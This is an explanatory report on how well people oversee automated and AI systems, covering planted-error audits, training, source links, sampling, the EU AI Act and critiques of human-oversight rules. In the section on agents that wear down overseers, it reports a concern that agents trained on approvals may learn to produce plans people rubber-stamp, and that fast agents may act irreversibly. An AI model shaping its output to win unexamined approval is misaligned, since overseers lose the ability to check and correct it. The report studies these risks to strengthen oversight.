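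At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. That rate may overstate the share of real weapons they would catch. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 planted images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. The study did not compare screeners who work with planted images to screeners who work without them.

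Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader. Young adults searched for faint letters or, in a second experiment, blurred discs that stood in for tumours. In one procedure, two people read each image and a reviewer settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and the researchers replaced the second readings with extra images that all contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and got feedback on them.

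With the blurred discs, planted targets raised both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and sensitivity stayed about the same. Chen and Howe therefore could not recommend a clinical trial. But they compared planted targets with a second reader, so planted targets may still help a reader who works alone. Planted targets also made people search longer. In the experiment with letters, they took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that no target was present, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading.

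Planted targets can also come in bursts. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 X-rayed bags, 2% of which contained a target. The experimenters interspersed ten blocks of 40 bags in which half the bags contained a target and people received feedback. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they raised more false alarms. Later studies of airport screeners and of specialists who screen for cervical cancer found that bursts also improved sensitivity. The effect wears off within a few dozen images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two people search together, or making people answer more slowly, did not raise the catch rate for rare targets.

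The planted errors also need to resemble the ones that matter. In the research that Chen and Howe review, frequently seeing one tool helped people find a rarer tool, but frequently seeing a water bottle did not help them find a gun. By analogy, planting wrong dates in AI summaries might do little to help a reader notice a missing contract clause. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram task in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer.

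Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting errors in the work of AI agents and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They did not test this. An organisation that tried it would have to write convincing errors and remove every one before anyone used the output.

### Training on failures

Training can also let people see an automated aid fail before they rely on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had met wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate inadequate checking. The result does not show how well people would recognise an unfamiliar kind of error, which depends on what they know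 about the work.

The programmers who fixed more silent defects after being shown how their first three solutions had performed may have benefited in a similar way. But training has limits. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which forcing steps at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common reasoning mistakes.

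Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers should regularly do the underlying work without AI. This would support their knowledge more directly, because an analyst who still writes some summaries herself has to decide what a good one contains, but the company would lose the AI's help for those hours.

### Evidence that is quick to check

A system could mark the passages it is least sure of, so that people know where to look. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of the meal task in which the AI stated its confidence whenever it was uncertain, and found no reliable difference between this and the plain explanation.

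Uncertainty marks can help readers only with errors that the system is unsure about. A reader who assumes that unmarked output is accurate will be less likely to find the other errors.

Showing the source next to a claim makes the claim quicker to check. Suppose checking a claim is worth one minute of the reader's time. Searching a long contract for the relevant clause might take five minutes, so she sensibly skips it. A link that opens the contract at the right clause might cut this to 20 seconds, making the check worthwhile even though she trusts the system as much as before. She can also compare the claim with the contract instead of with her memory, which should help her tell correct claims from incorrect ones.

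That reasoning holds only if she opens the link. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, so citations that nobody opens could make errors harder to catch. A link to one clause also won't show her that the summary left out another.

If readers can't check an AI's explanation of its reasoning, the explanation is less useful to them than a source. Green cites several studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and one in which people who could see a model's workings were less able to detect and correct its errors.

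### Reading a small sample closely

An organisation that can't read everything carefully can read a random sample carefully. If a share p of outputs is wrong and the reader finds every error in the sample, the chance of finding at least one error among n outputs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 2% of outputs are wrong, a reader needs a sample of at least log(0.05) / log(0.98) outputs, which rounds up to 149. If she catches only 60% of the errors in the outputs she checks, the rate at which she finds errors drops to 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, and she needs a sample of 249.

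| True error rate | Sample needed if the reader finds every error | Sample needed if the reader finds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

These samples are large enough to show that errors occur, but too small to measure how often. Three errors in 149 outputs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 6%. Estimating a 2% rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 outputs.

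Checking only a sample also leaves most errors in place. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries are wrong and a reviewer has 1,000 minutes. If she spends a minute on each and catches 30% of the errors, she removes six. If she instead spends nearly seven minutes on each of 149 summaries and finds every error in them, she removes about three. But the close reading lets her estimate how often the system errs, which she can't do from light checking because she doesn't know how many errors she missed.

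She could combine the two by closely rereading a random sample of summaries that she or her colleagues have already accepted. The errors she finds would show what ordinary checking misses, and she could then spend more time on the kinds of summary that contain them. This doesn't work for actions that nobody can undo, such as some payments, because the money has already left the account by the time anyone finds the mistake.

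### Which remedies have lasted for weeks

Most of these experiments were short. People spent 15 minutes on average on the meal task and about an hour on the writing tasks. People who see a forcing question every day for a month might start to answer it automatically, much as people stop reading a familiar warning.

Planted errors have been used in practice for much longer. Airports plant them routinely, and Evans and colleagues did so in a hospital for nine months. This shows that planting is practical and can measure the catch rate in real work, but not that it raises the catch rate over weeks or months, because neither study compared people who had planted cases with people who didn't.

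The best evidence of a benefit lasting weeks comes from the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, in which changing the look of the warnings still helped students refuse risky apps after three weeks. That remedy keeps people reading warnings but may not help them judge AI-written text.

### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system. Finally, they must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

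Awareness of that tendency may not be enough. The people whom Vicente and Matute warned about AI errors still did worse than people without AI. Vicente and Matute also point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. A company could satisfy the wording on automation bias with a paragraph in the user manual, without knowing how many errors its staff catch.

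These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in listed high-risk areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

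### Abilities that people may lack

Green argues that rules of this kind assume abilities that people don't have. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how officials should oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, but an agency can get around this by having an official approve every output. Others let officials depart from the algorithm's recommendation, but Green cites evidence that they often make worse decisions when they do. For example, US judges detained defendants whose risk scores supported release, and did this more often to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score.

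Seven of the documents call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines it precisely, but they suggest that officials should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all other relevant information. Green argues that the first two don't reliably improve decisions and that the third is very hard to achieve. For example, police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

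How often officials disagree with an algorithm doesn't show whether they overrule it in the right cases. Frequent agreement is therefore a poor test of whether an official is really deciding, though some guidance treats it as a sign that they aren't.

Green is most concerned that oversight rules make bad algorithms look safe. An agency can adopt a flawed system, require an official to approve its output, and blame the official when something goes wrong. He proposes that agencies justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. An agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved its justification.

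His evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is broad, but calling an override harmful sometimes depends on a value judgment. A judge who detains someone with a low risk score may be acting on prejudice or on a fact the score doesn't include. The proposal to demand evidence before adoption doesn't depend on settling such cases, because agencies would have to test their own arrangements.

### Agents that wear down their overseers

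Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make the problem worse because using them erodes the abilities that oversight needs, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, following a long plan and reading material that arrives faster than they can absorb it. Approving becomes routine, and the person's skills fade because the agent does the work. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, simple plans that people approve without much thought.

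*Regulating AI Agents (2026)* notes that people may be unable to follow agents that work at superhuman speed, and that stopping an agent doesn't help if it has already done something irreversible. Close oversight also costs money and makes agents less useful, since part of the reason for using them is that they can work alone.

The evidence that skills fade without practice, such as the study of Polish endoscopists, is better than the evidence that oversight itself causes the decline. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of tedious reviewing and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. That study concerned writing, so it can't show how checking affects people. Some programmers got better at finding silent defects after feedback, which suggests that a decline isn't inevitable.

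Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. The second is that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second reason is persuasive where each update brings new kinds of error, because what people learned about the old version may mislead them about the new one.

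Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies combine several remedies, such as breaks, separate reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work, and records of how long each review takes. If reviewers spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, they may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such records are workplace surveillance and that people may start trying to produce good review times instead of good reviews. A reviewer who knows that her employer times her can leave the page open while she does something else.

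### Reasons to keep a human check

Whether a human check reduces errors depends on the system as well as the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 2% of correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, she corrects 60 and spoils 16, a large improvement. If only 50 are wrong, she corrects 15 and spoils 19, leaving four more errors than before. The check could still be worthwhile in the second case if a missed error does much more harm than a needless change.

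Green himself mentions a case where people caught many errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many of its mistakes. Staff who can see facts missing from the algorithm's data have something to check the score against, which people often lack when reviewing an AI's answer to an unfamiliar question.

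Discretion also matters beyond accuracy. Rules can't anticipate every situation, and Green accepts that officials need room to respond to a person's circumstances. He opposes both abandoning human oversight and banning government algorithms altogether.

Naming a person responsible for checking AI output may also improve the check. Le and Kunz found that people were more likely to accept faulty output when it was unclear who had to check it. But the named person also needs time to look and the authority to refuse the output. Without these, naming someone only determines who gets blamed, which is the outcome Green warns about.

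People affected by a decision also need someone who can hear their objection and change the result. Appeals avoid some of the problems of routine checking, where the reviewer has to find rare errors among many correct outputs. Complaints probably contain a larger share of wrong decisions, and the person complaining may supply a fact that neither the algorithm nor the first official had. But appeals can't replace earlier checks. As Green notes, many people don't know they can ask for a review or lack the means to do so, and the harm may already have happened by the time a review corrects the decision.
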